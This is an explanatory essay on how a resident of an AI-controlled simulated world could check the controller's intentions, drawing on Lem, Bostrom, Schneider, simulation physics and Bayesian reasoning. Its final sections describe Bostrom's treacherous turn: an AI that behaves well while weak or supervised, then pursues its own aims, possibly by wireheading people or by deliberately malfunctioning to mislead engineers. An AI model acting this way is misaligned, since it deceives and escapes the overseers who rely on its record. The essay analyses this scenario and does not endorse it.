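# Verifying the intentions of a powerful AI that controls a person's environment

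## What it means for an AI to control a person's surroundings

An AI controls a person's surroundings when it decides what that person sees, hears and learns about the world. Recommendation systems already do this in a weak form by choosing much of what people read. In the extreme form, the person lives inside a world that the AI computes, including the weather and the neighbours. If the AI is also far more capable than the person, nearly all the evidence about whether its plans for them are good or bad comes from the AI itself.

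Mara, an invented example, agreed to a brain scan shortly before her body died. She now lives in a pleasant town by the sea, with a market, a library and neighbours she has grown fond of. The same computer generates the town and runs her mind, and an AI operates all of it. The AI talks to her whenever she likes and says that it wants her to flourish. In six years it has done nothing to suggest otherwise, but Mara would like to know whether it is telling the truth.

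Mara is an *upload*, a mind that runs as a computer program after the brain it came from was scanned. Her town is a *simulated world*, surroundings that a machine computes and feeds to her as experience. The AI that governs the surroundings is the *controller*, and anyone who lives in them is a *resident*. The terms "controller" and "resident" also apply without uploading, such as when one AI controls a man's house, phone and front door.

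An *intention* is what the controller is trying to bring about, as distinct from what it is doing. If the controller mends Mara's roof, the roof looks the same whether the controller wants her to be comfortable, wants to stop her asking why a computed roof leaks, or gets a reward from its owners for every resident who does not complain.

*Verification* here means a check whose result would probably differ if the controller's intentions were bad. If Mara asks the controller whether it wishes her well and it says yes, she has verified very little, because a hostile controller would also have every reason to say yes. A check can be useful without being perfect. Thermometers are sometimes wrong, but doctors use them because a fever usually changes the reading. *Transparency* means making the AI's workings, reasons or records open to inspection. This helps with verification but may not be nearly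 enough, because the controller could give Mara ten million pages of accurate logs that she cannot understand, or logs that it wrote for her to see. *Trust* means relying on someone's goodwill or commitment without checking each act, as a patient does with a surgeon during an operation.

### Degrees of control

Under *control of reports*, the first degree, the AI decides what information reaches the resident through screens, cameras and messages. A driver who follows a navigation app through an unfamiliar city is in this position. If the app wrongly shows a bridge as closed, she turns off and may never learn that it was open. But she can still walk to the river and check, because the app doesn't control what she sees with her own eyes.

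*Control of the senses*, the second degree, takes that away. The AI produces everything the resident perceives but leaves their thinking and memory alone. A virtual-reality headset does part of this by supplying what the wearer sees and hears. She still remembers putting it on, can do sums in her head, and may notice that a door has moved since yesterday. Unlike a resident under full control of the senses, she can also feel the chair under her and take the headset off.

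The third degree is *control of the mind*, in which the AI runs the resident's mind and could alter memory and reasoning. Dreams are the closest ordinary experience to this. A dreamer has breakfast with a grandmother who died years ago and finds nothing odd about it. The scene is false, and the dreamer also lacks the judgment that would normally notice this. Nobody directs a dream, so the comparison applies only to how the experience feels.

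Each degree of control includes the powers of the weaker ones. A controller has control of a person's mind, rather than only her senses, if it runs the mind. A mind can be software without the controller running it. If Mara's mind ran on a sealed computer of its own, connected only by a cable that carried sights and sounds in and movements out, the controller of the town would control only her senses. But here the controller runs both the town and her mind, so it could pause her, copy her, or delete a suspicion without leaving a gap she could notice. It may never have altered her memories, but her recollection of six undisturbed years can't confirm this, because a careful alteration would leave her with the same recollection.

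### Three questions that people run together

When Mara wonders whether the AI is sincere, she may be asking whether her surroundings are what they seem, what the AI intends, or whether its intentions will last.

Even someone who knows that she lives in a simulated world can be wrong about her surroundings. Mara's neighbours might be other uploads or figures that the controller animates, and the letters from her sister outside might come from her sister or from the controller. Even if Mara could establish that every neighbour was a person and every letter was genuine, she would still not know what the controller was planning for the town.

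The same is true of a real brick town on a real coast, where Mara has her old body. An AI could rule that town through the power supply, the police, the food deliveries and the news, and could intend to work the inhabitants to death. A simulated town may have a kind ruler who built it because the residents' bodies had failed and they had nowhere else to go. Deception about the surroundings is some evidence of malice, since whoever lies about the neighbours may lie about other matters, but it is weak evidence. Families have hidden a grave diagnosis from a patient out of love, and a kind controller might hide things for similar reasons.

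Even if Mara learned beyond doubt that the controller wants her to flourish today, she couldn't be sure it would treat her well later. Its owners might sell the company next year, and the buyers might retrain or replace the AI. An AI that improves itself might change its own aims in the process. Its treatment of Mara could also change while its aim stayed the same, if she had mistaken its concern for total happiness for concern for her. A controller that wants as much happiness as possible among its residents would look after Mara well until it could use her share of the computer to house ten people happier than she is.

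### Why a hostile controller might behave well

Six years of good treatment are weaker evidence of the controller's good intentions than they seem, because there are reasons to expect that many controllers with bad aims would not show them early.

The controller may treat residents well because contented people more readily supply something it needs, such as their work, their consent to some later change, or a record of how people choose when they feel free. It may also behave well because people outside the simulated world can still inspect it or shut it down. If it cannot tell when it is being tested, it has reason to act as if it always is. Or it may not care about Mara at all. An indifferent controller can run a pleasant town for years because doing so takes few resources, then stop when somebody else wants the hardware.

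The controller also loses little by waiting, because a program does not age and time inside a simulated world need not pass at the same rate as time outside. If the computer ran Mara and her town a thousand times faster than the outside world, she could experience ten years of decent treatment while less than four days passed for the people outside who might otherwise catch the controller out.

A hostile controller might have no reason to deceive Mara, since it has power over her thoughts and nothing to fear from her. If it also had no outside audience and no use for her contentment, it could do as it liked from the first day, and six good years would be evidence in its favour. But Mara does not know whether it has an audience or what use she might be to it. How far those years should reassure her depends on how likely they would be under each kind of controller, and she has little to base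 those estimates on.

### Yampolskiy's personal universes

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposed an arrangement much like Mara's, in which superintelligent AIs would give each person a simulated universe of their own. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to avoid a difficulty in value alignment, the task of getting an AI to act on what people value. He divides the task into learning each person's values, combining them into something everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes the first part will be solved, sets the third aside, and argues that the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

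He observes that moral philosophers have tried for centuries to reduce moral preferences to a coherent code. Work on voting points to the same difficulty. Condorcet's paradox, the subject of one of the studies he cites, is a small example. Suppose Mara and two neighbours must choose the character of their town. Mara prefers quiet, then festive, then wild. The second resident prefers festive, then wild, then quiet, and the third prefers wild, then quiet, then festive. Two of the three prefer quiet to festive, two prefer festive to wild, and two prefer wild to quiet, so whichever they choose, a majority would prefer something else.

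If each person had a separate universe, people would no longer have to vote on a shared environment. What Yampolskiy calls an *individual simulated universe* would keep adjusting itself to its resident's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what the person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A resident could ask for danger, rule as a king or live as a slave, and undo an action they came to regret. People could visit one another's universes, or share one if they settled on values that suited them both, with the option of a "divorce".

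Residents could be emulations (uploads), whose minds could be controlled, or living people in complete virtual reality, whose senses could be controlled while robots looked after their bodies. Yampolskiy thinks software residents are easier to modify, back up and reset to earlier memories, while biological ones probably keep a stronger continuity of identity. He thinks it "probably desirable" for both kinds to forget that they are not in base reality, the physical world that holds the computers, so that they avoid solipsism syndrome, in which a person comes to feel that nothing outside their own mind is real. A benevolent controller that followed this plan would therefore deliberately deceive Mara about her surroundings for her own good.

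The proposal assumes what Mara wants to check. Yampolskiy openly assumes a well-aligned AI that will not tamper with residents to raise its own satisfaction scores, and he lists the superintelligence that would run base reality and allocate resources among the universes as an unsolved concern. He suggests measuring how well a universe serves its resident by asking for their opinion inside it, and again outside it while they watch a recording of themselves, but he concedes that such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse. He also counts it as an advantage that a failure of one universe's AI would harm only that universe and its inhabitants, though this does not protect those inhabitants.

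His claim that the scheme is strictly better for anyone who does not want others to be worse served also seems too strong. Some people value the company of real people or knowing where they are. In a private universe whose nature they had forgotten, they would only feel that they had these things.

### How far the technology has come

Nobody can yet upload a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. Mara has to be an emulation if she is to be the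 woman who agreed to the scan.

Meaningful progress towards that is limited to small animals. The website for the same survey, *Research Report* (2025), gives about 140,000 neurons for an adult fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Work on the fly is much further along. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and others that covers more than 127,000 fly neurons, takes its connections from a wiring map and has a single fitted parameter. Experiments supported 91 per cent of its 164 predictions.

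In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model drew on Shiu's published work, and Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), pointed out that only the layout and number of connections in the underlying model were measured. Other software predicted the remaining properties, or the modellers assigned them a single value for the whole brain.

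A second wave of demonstrations followed in September, after Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensing to acting, and the fly in his title, which appears to play a video game, makes little use of what it sees. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the survey's contributors expects a human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades".

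Generated worlds have reached the public sooner. Google's paying subscribers in the United States have been able to create and explore them since January 2026, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers announced in *Project Genie* (2026). In October, Google DeepMind unveiled a stronger system, Genie 4, initially available to a small group of testers. It produces photorealistic scenes with sound and characters who hold conversations, and a user can change the weather or add a person by typing a request while the scene runs. A language model plans events and checks the pictures, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*.

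Genie 4 supplies only sight and sound. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reported that details drift and objects change or vanish. The system can keep a scene consistent for two minutes at most, so six years in Mara's town would take about 1.6 million two-minute stretches.

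## Whether a person can tell from inside that the surroundings are false

In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes imagined a powerful demon trying to deceive him. Schneider (2024), in *Illusory world skepticism*, calls these the darkest passages of the book, because the demon could falsify both the world around him and his own reasoning. Descartes remained certain only that he existed, since the demon could not deceive him if he didn't. He recovered the rest of his knowledge by arguing that a good God exists and would not deceive him.

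Mara cannot use that reply, because her controller takes the place Descartes gave to God, and she is trying to establish whether it is good. If she reasons that the AI is kind and that a kind AI would not lie, she has already assumed that it is good. Descartes offered proofs that God exists and is good, but a demon able to corrupt his reasoning could have made a bad proof look sound to him. A good AI might also not be honest. In Yampolskiy's personal universes, a benevolent controller would let residents forget where they are.

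### Lem's phantomatic machine

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem treated this as an engineering problem. His *Summa Technologiae* (1964) described a machine that feeds a person's senses so well that they can't tell the result from ordinary life. He called the technique *phantomatics*, and explained in *Lem's Opinion* that this was his name for virtual reality.

He begins with a simpler device that falls short. A man sits on a veranda smelling a rose while engineers record the signals in all his nerves. They then lay him in a tepid bath in a dark room and play the recording back, and he sees the garden again. But if he tries to get up, the recording continues unchanged, and when he reaches for a railing, his hand closes on air.

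Phantomatics removes this mismatch with feedback. The machine picks up the signals that the man's brain sends to his muscles and instantly changes the signals it sends back. If he turns his head in a pharaoh's throne room, the machine has to show him the wall that was behind him. Nobody needs to script his visit, because the program can be as general as "Egypt in the days of the eleventh dynasty". The machine fills in the details from stored facts as he comes to them, much as a dreaming brain does.

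Lem's phantomatic machine controls a person's senses but not his thinking, so he still decides for himself how to interpret what he sees. Lem used a separate word, *cerebromatics*, for altering the brain itself, which would be control of the mind.

A customer who remembers buying a ticket knows that he entered a show, but he may not be able to tell when it has ended. In Lem's example, a customer orders a trip to the Rockies, enjoys it and wakes up. An assistant removes the electrodes and sees him to the door, and in the street he finds houses collapsing and a saucer full of Martians coming down. Then he is back in the armchair, where a technician explains that he has had a higher-level program. He goes home to bed, and the next morning he discovers that an old wartime shell has destroyed his office, which could be real or another part of the program.

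Old wartime shells do sometimes explode, so he can't tell whether he ever left. Any apparent exit may be another simulated scene, a problem that Lem and Philip K. Dick both used in their fiction. Mara would face the same problem if her controller announced that it had built her a new body and returned her to the physical world. She might wake in a hospital bed with a nurse beside her, but the computer that produced the town could also be producing the bed and the nurse.

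### Lem's tests

Lem's machine controls the signals in the nerves but can't control the chemistry of the blood, so he suggests doing about a hundred squats as a test. In real life the muscles would fill with lactic acid and the heart would pound, whereas in a vision a person could do a thousand without getting tired. Lem then explains that the operators could defeat this test by letting the customer's body move, or by putting more carbon dioxide in the air he breathes, which would make him pant. An upload such as Mara can't use the test because she has no blood, and the controller computes her tiredness along with her surroundings.

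Lem also suggests talking to a renowned philosopher or psychologist. A machine that can imitate an intelligent person has to be far more complex than one that produces landscapes and Martians, so good conversation would be a sign that the surroundings are real. In *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, Livingston (1996) reports a stricter version, in which the customer would have to talk to a genius because Lem expected machines to imitate ordinary people without much trouble. Lem later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it is to imitate ordinary conversation.

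This test can expose only a machine that is less capable than the person it imitates. Livingston wrote in 1996 that every existing machine would fail it. By 2024, Schneider thought that the better language models could arguably pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation alone whether the other party is human. Mara's controller is more capable than any human genius, so if she has a dazzling conversation with a professor in the library, she learns only that somebody or something clever produced it.

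Lem's best test relies on a trivial fact that only the customer knows, such as that a drawer in his desk at home sticks. Lem assumed that the machine could not read this from the customer's memory, because each brain stores memories in its own code and deciphering one person's code reveals nothing about another's. If the drawer sticks when the customer goes home and pulls it, the world is very probably real, unless somebody studied his furniture before the show. If it slides open, the world seems to be an illusion, but this isn't proof, because his wife may tell him that she had a carpenter fix the drawer that morning.

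Lem concluded that a person can find it highly probable, but never certain, that they are in the real world. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) interprets Lem as thinking that only a check based on private details could work.

The test is stronger than the carpenter example suggests, because the customer can repeat it. Suppose he checks five private details and finds that all of them have changed since yesterday. If each change had a one in ten chance of an innocent explanation, and the explanations were independent, the chance that all five changes were innocent would be one in 100,000. The machine could invent an excuse for each change, but the excuses would not all be believable.

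A person who suspects that his surroundings are false has to check them alone. Lem wrote that "a phantomatic world is a world of total solitude". If the person tells a friend what he suspects and how he plans to test it, he may be telling the machine that controls his surroundings. *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie* (Wojewoda, 2018) describes a mild version of this in everyday life, where typing a question into a search engine can reveal the asker's position and preferences to whoever keeps the records. Lem compared the contest between person and machine to chess. The machines of his day beat mediocre players but lost to excellent ones, and he expected them to beat everyone one day.

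### Livingston's objection

In 1991, Lem wrote that virtual-reality equipment had proved him right. He boasted that he had made an original forecast and that it had nearly come true. Livingston replied that Lem had combined several different claims. The most cautious is that a perfect illusion, one whose artificial origin the person cannot recognise, is logically possible. No headset could confirm that, because it is a matter of logic. A much bolder claim is that nature allows such an illusion and engineers will one day produce it. Livingston also identifies a modest version, in which engineers only approximate some experiences, such as the sights and sounds of things that don't reply.

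Livingston thought 1990s hardware supported only the modest version, while everything unsettling in Lem depends on the bold one. People who can take the headset off don't need to worry about false endings, and Genie 4, thirty years later, is no harder to leave.

Livingston also doubted that the bold claim could ever come true, because what people see depends on what they already know. He gave the example of four visitors looking at the same compact disc player on a low table. One sees a black box, another takes it for an amplifier, and a third recognises a CD player. The fourth knows that it is John's old player, just back from the repair shop, with the scratch that little Tommy made. A generic CD player would satisfy the first three, but the fourth would look for the scratch. Livingston then imagined a visitor who wrongly believes that John's player has a scratch. He argued that to fool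 this visitor, the machine must show what the visitor expects rather than what John's house contains, so it would need a complete and accurate record of his relevant beliefs. This would amount to mind-reading, which Livingston considered scientifically impossible.

The case of the mistaken visitor is weaker than it looks, because he would find no scratch in John's actual house either and would conclude that he had misremembered. Real surroundings often surprise people, so a convincing fake only has to surprise them about as often and in the same ways. A controller that copied John's house faithfully would fool him without knowing anything about his beliefs.

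Only the drawer test remains. If the controller has never seen the house, it must get the details from the person's memory or guess them. Mara has few chances to use this test because her town is a new place, not a copy of her old home, so she doesn't already know how its drawers should behave. She could test only the things that supposedly come from her old life, such as her sister's letters.

### Whether a controller can read an upload's memory

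Lem and Livingston both assumed that the machine could not read memories. This assumption largely fails for an upload like Mara, because the controller runs her mind and so has a complete record of her mental state at every moment.

The controller could use a record of Mara's brain to deceive her even if it couldn't read her memories. If each brain stores memories in its own code, the controller might search the data for billions of neurons without being able to tell which ones encode the drawer. But it could copy Mara, show the copy a forged letter and watch how she reacts. If the copy frowns at "dear sister" because the sisters always used nicknames, the controller could delete that copy, change the greeting and try again on a fresh one. Mara would receive only a version that a hundred copies of her had already accepted.

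If Mara's mind ran on its own sealed computer, she would have some protection, because the controller would have to work out what she knew from what she said and did. But it could still learn a lot from six years of conversation, and the seal would not protect her older memories if somebody had kept the original scan. Livingston's objection is therefore strong only against a controller that has access to neither her mind nor a copy of it.

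### Tests from physics

Some physicists have looked for signs that the universe is a computer simulation. *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) starts from how physicists now compute the forces inside atomic nuclei. Because a computer cannot handle continuous space, they use a grid of separate points called a lattice. If our universe were computed this way, the grid might leave traces.

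A grid has preferred directions. In a city laid out in square blocks, a walk of one kilometre as the crow flies is longer on foot if it runs diagonally across the blocks than if it follows a street. Something similar happens to particles on a cubic lattice. For a particle without mass, Beane and colleagues give this relation, in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are both 1:

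sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

Here b is the distance between neighbouring points, E is the particle's energy, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are its momentum along the three edges of the grid. At low momentum the formula reduces to the ordinary law, E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃², which treats all directions alike. At very high momentum the energy also depends on direction, and its maximum is about 1.8/b along an edge of the grid and 2.6/b along the diagonal of a cube.

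The grid therefore sets a ceiling on energy, and the most energetic particles known are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. Standard physics predicts a limit for them even without a grid, because protons above a certain energy collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe and lose energy. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts this limit at around 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, while Beane and colleagues used a figure about ten times higher. Observatories do see the number of cosmic rays fall off at such energies. Because rays this energetic reach us, the grid's ceiling can't be much lower, so 1/b would have to be at least roughly 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts. The grid points would then be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, around a trillionth of the width of a proton.

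If the grid were only just fine enough to allow the highest cosmic ray energies observed, the grid itself would limit those energies, and the directions of the most energetic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. If the grid were finer, ordinary collisions would limit the energies first and hide the pattern. Finding no pattern therefore puts an upper limit on the grid's spacing but doesn't rule out a grid.

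They also looked for signs of a grid in the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. A crude grid would add an amount proportional to the muon's mass times the grid's spacing. In 2012, the measured and predicted values differed by about three parts in a billion. To explain the whole difference, the spacing would have to be nearly 3,000 times larger than the cosmic rays allow, so under the same assumptions the grid can't be the cause.

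Those assumptions are demanding, because they require the simulators to compute the universe from its basic physics, on a classical computer, with one rigid cubic grid and the crudest available method. Beane and colleagues concede that physicists already correct for many of the grid's distortions in their own calculations, and that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would lack such corrections. They add that simulators with finite resources could never shrink the grid spacing to zero, so discovery remains possible in principle.

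The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that can run them almost never do so in significant numbers, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) doubts that anyone would build a simulation on a uniform grid across the observable universe, because he thinks it would waste a huge amount of computing power.

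### Arguments that the universe is not a simulation

In 2017, Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin argued that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some journalists reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers, or could produce the appearance of such systems without computing their physics.

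In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal and colleagues (2025) argue from a result in logic that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues think that a complete theory of physics must include a layer of such truths that no algorithm can capture, so a computer could reproduce only the rest.

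*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) argues that Faizal and colleagues have not ruled out simulation, because proving things about a process is different from running it. In the mathematical Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. Any laptop can work out the next step, even though no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. To rule out simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that some physical process has to solve such a problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one that does.

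The title of a third paper, published in 2025 by the astrophysicist F. Vazza, calls it "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. Vazza bases this on astrophysical constraints. Bostrom replies that such a critique assumes the simulation must be fully comprehensive, when it only has to look real to the observers inside.

### Why one person's surroundings are cheap to fake

Beane and colleagues give a rough rule for how much computation it takes to simulate nuclear matter on a lattice. The amount rises with the fifth power of the box's width and falls with the sixth power of the lattice spacing, so halving the spacing takes 64 times as much computation. The larger boxes physicists had simulated were about six femtometres across, a few times the width of a proton. By this rule, a box one metre across with the same spacing would take about 10⁷¹ times as much computation.

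Mara's controller can avoid nearly all of this. It only has to supply what reaches her senses, which take in very little of the world. The inside of a wall need not exist until she drills into it. If she puts a breadcrumb under a microscope, the controller can invent its structure as she focuses. Bostrom points out that computer games already create scenery only where the player goes. The hard part is remembering, since the hole in the wall must still be there next week, but the controller only has to store what she has noticed. More residents would make the work harder, because their observations would have to agree.

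The same shortcut defeats the physical tests. Suppose Mara builds a cosmic-ray detector. The controller can choose numbers for the display that favour no direction, without computing any cosmic rays. Bostrom expects that simulators could alter instrument readings and data files in this way. If an observer noticed a mistake anyway, the simulators could edit the observer's brain or restart the simulation from an earlier point.

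Physicists who find no trace of a grid have therefore learned something about how their universe could have been computed, but almost nothing about whether a capable controller is faking one person's surroundings.

A controller could still tell a resident the truth, but the resident could be sure only that something controlled what they saw. Bostrom imagines a window popping up saying that the reader lives in a computer simulation. A headset could display the same message, falsely, to a man lying in an ordinary bed.

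### Whether a simulated world is a deception

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers accepts that nobody can know they are not in a simulation, but thinks this matters less than it seems to. In *The Matrix*, a child says that there is no spoon. Schneider quotes Chalmers's correction: "There is a spoon—a digital spoon." On this view, a simulated object is a real object made of bits, so if Mara's cup holds her tea and breaks when she drops it, it is a real cup. Similarly, physicists have several times revised their account of what spoons are made of without concluding that spoons don't exist.

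Schneider agrees that simulated worlds are real in that sense. But she objects that "real" can also mean "not an illusion", and that a world can be real in one sense but not the other. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a simulation to mislead its inhabitants, with false laws of nature, a fake history and an invented religion. The objects in Pandora's world exist, but the people there are badly wrong about where they are and what has happened. She contrasts Pandora's simulation with those of particle collisions at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the designers aim for accuracy.

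She also argues that a deceptive simulation is a serious possibility for us, though its probability may not reach ten per cent. This part is more speculative, because she assumes that Bostrom's argument makes a simulation likely, that the builders would be superintelligent AIs, and that these may deceive because present-day systems sometimes do. Her distinction doesn't depend on that estimate, and it fits Mara's situation well. Chalmers' argument reassures Mara about the cup. It gives her much less reassurance about a neighbour who turns out to have no mind, because a friend must have one, and none about a letter that her sister never wrote.

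Schneider defines an illusory world as one in which a malevolent architect set out to deceive on a large scale. Mara could not apply this definition even if she examined every object in town, because it depends on the architect's intention. The controller in Yampolskiy's scheme does not fit the definition, because it deceives people for their own good.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam offered another reason for thinking that a person cannot be completely deceived. He held that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has some suitable connection with it. An ant that leaves a line in the sand resembling Winston Churchill has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had any connection with him. Putnam then imagined people who had always been brains in vats, with a computer supplying their experience. Their word "vat" has no connection with real vats and refers, at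 most, to something in the computer's output. When one of them says "I am a brain in a vat", the sentence is therefore false, because he is not a brain in a vat in the only sense his words can have.

The argument doesn't help a recently uploaded person. Mara learned the words "brain", "computer" and "sea" while living among real brains, computers and seas, so if she says that she is a program and that the sea outside her window contains no water, she means what anyone else would mean, and she is right. A child who had grown up in the town would be closer to Putnam's case, but even that child could think that something it had no words for was misleading it. If the controller also controls her mind, Mara can't be certain that she isn't that child, since the controller could have made her memories of an earlier life.

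### What the tests yield at each degree of control

How much a test can tell a resident depends on what the controller can reach.

| Test | Control of reports | Control of the senses | Control of the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to look | Exposes false reports about anything within reach | The controller supplies the view | The controller can also alter the memory of it |
| A hundred squats | Unnecessary, since the senses are free | Works if the machine leaves the blood and the air alone | Fails, because the controller computes the fatigue |
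| The stuck drawer | Works, because the AI cannot change what the hand feels | Works until the controller learns the secret | Fails, because the controller can use or change the memory |
| Talking to a genius | Works face to face, but not by telephone | Exposes only a machine less capable than the genius | The controller can make dull talk seem brilliant |
| A physics experiment | Works if the AI does not control the instruments | Shows whatever readings the controller supplies | The controller can also change how the resident reasons about them |

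If the AI controls only what a person senses, the person learns more from finding errors than from finding none. If five private details are wrong, something is probably amiss, but if all five are right, the world may be real or the AI may be well informed. When the AI also controls the person's mind, even finding an error is not reliable evidence, because the AI could implant a vivid memory of finding a flaw that was never there.

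Testing may also carry a risk. Bostrom cites Preston Greene's 2020 argument that simulators who want to study how ordinary civilisations develop might shut a simulation down once its inhabitants had proof that they were in one. Bostrom agrees that if a decisive experiment existed, we should probably not perform it. Mara already knows that her town is simulated, so that discovery does not threaten her. She might still hesitate to expose her neighbours if the controller is keeping her to see how she behaves among people she believes are real.

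Suppose she proves that half her neighbours are figures the controller animates. A kind controller might have added them because there were too few uploads to keep her company, while a hostile one might have done it to keep her docile. Say, for illustration, that six in ten kind controllers and eight in ten hostile ones would do this. If she had thought the two equally likely beforehand, discovering this enormous deception should raise her estimate that the controller is hostile only from 50 to 57 per cent.

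She might learn more from a smaller lie. If she caught the controller forging a letter from her sister that urged her to agree to a change to her own mind, she would struggle to think of a kind reason for it.

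## What the AI's conduct and chosen evidence show about its intentions

Mara may never catch the controller forging a letter, but she has seen six years of good conduct from it. It has mended her roof, kept its promises and comforted her when a friend moved away.

### Counting kind days

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which this record should change her estimate of the controller. In odds form it is:

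odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the controller is good ÷ probability of the evidence if it is bad)

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75 per cent probability that the controller is good. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If good and bad controllers are equally likely to produce a piece of evidence, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence neutral.

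Suppose Mara starts at even odds that the controller is good, and that a good controller is kind every day. A bad one tries to seem kind but fails on 1 per cent of days, and each day is independent of the others. The chance that a bad controller gets through 100 days without a lapse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, which raises her probability that the controller is good from 50 to about 73 per cent. After six years without a lapse, the odds that it is good would be more than three billion to one.

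Milgrom gives the example of a system with an unknown failure rate, for which a period without failure is good news. People judge lifts and aircraft engines in roughly this way. But unlike a lift, a controller may be able to choose when it fails.

If a bad controller's kindness is a single plan, the days are no longer independent. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a bad controller would adopt such a plan and keep to it, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be cruel on the first day. One kind day then gives a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and a probability of about 56 per cent that the controller is good. The next two thousand kind days don't change that probability, because a controller that follows the plan is kind on all of them. If every bad controller would pretend, Mara learns nothing even from the first day.

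She doesn't know which sort of bad controller she might be dealing with, so she has to average over the possibilities. The last row of this table weights the three sorts equally.

| If the controller is bad, it | After 100 kind days | After one year | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1% of days, independently | 73% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| Follows one plan, with probability 0.8 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
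| Always pretends | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Could be any of these, with equal probability | 58% | 62% | 62.5% |

In the last row, Mara's estimate hardly changes after the first year. By then a careless bad controller would almost certainly have lapsed, so the main remaining possibilities are a good controller and a bad one that would never lapse. If *q* is the share of bad controllers that would never lapse, a perfect record can raise her confidence that the controller is good from 50 per cent to at most 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). To become 95 per cent sure, she would have to believe that only about one bad controller in twenty would never lapse, and she can't find out whether that is true by watching for longer.

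An unkind day would change the resident's estimate much more. If good controllers hurt a resident without explanation on one day in 1,000 and bad ones on one day in 100, a single such day lowers her confidence that her controller is good from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. But a bad controller that pretends well won't hurt her without explanation.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom described a plan of this kind that depends on how powerful the AI is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a period in which self-driving vehicles and military robots cause less accidental harm as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a much more general AI in a sealed environment. Its behaviour inspires more confidence as its intelligence grows, so the team lets it out.

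The AI may then make what Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. It cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it starts to pursue its own aims without warning. The team was persuaded by a real record of improvement, but a hostile AI would have produced the same record.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, explains why an AI may stop cooperating once it becomes powerful. An agent that cannot take what it wants by force does better by trading and cooperating. It may also want to look friendly if its operators can shut it down or change its goals. It loses both reasons to behave well once it can overpower other agents and resist its operators.

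A treacherous turn doesn't require deceit. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. Later it discovers that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. For six years, Mara's controller could have sincerely wanted her to be content, and it could still discover next spring which change to her mind would keep her content permanently.

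He also describes an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its builders to give its successor similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose in a way that teaches the engineers a false lesson and leads them to trust the next system.

The controller has been far stronger than Mara since she arrived, so she can't infer from its power over her whether it will still turn on her. That depends on whether anyone outside can stop it. Suppose that a good controller would always be kind, and that a bad one would certainly be kind while outsiders could shut it down but would have only a 10 per cent chance of staying kind for a year after they lost that ability. If Mara began 50 per cent confident that the controller was good, six years of kindness under supervision wouldn't change her confidence, but one unsupervised year of kindness would raise it to 91 per cent.

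Mara would need to know that the supervision had ended, and that the controller knew it had, before she could use that year as evidence. She would have to rely on the controller for both facts. The controller might also have larger ambitions than she imagines and still be waiting for the power to achieve them.

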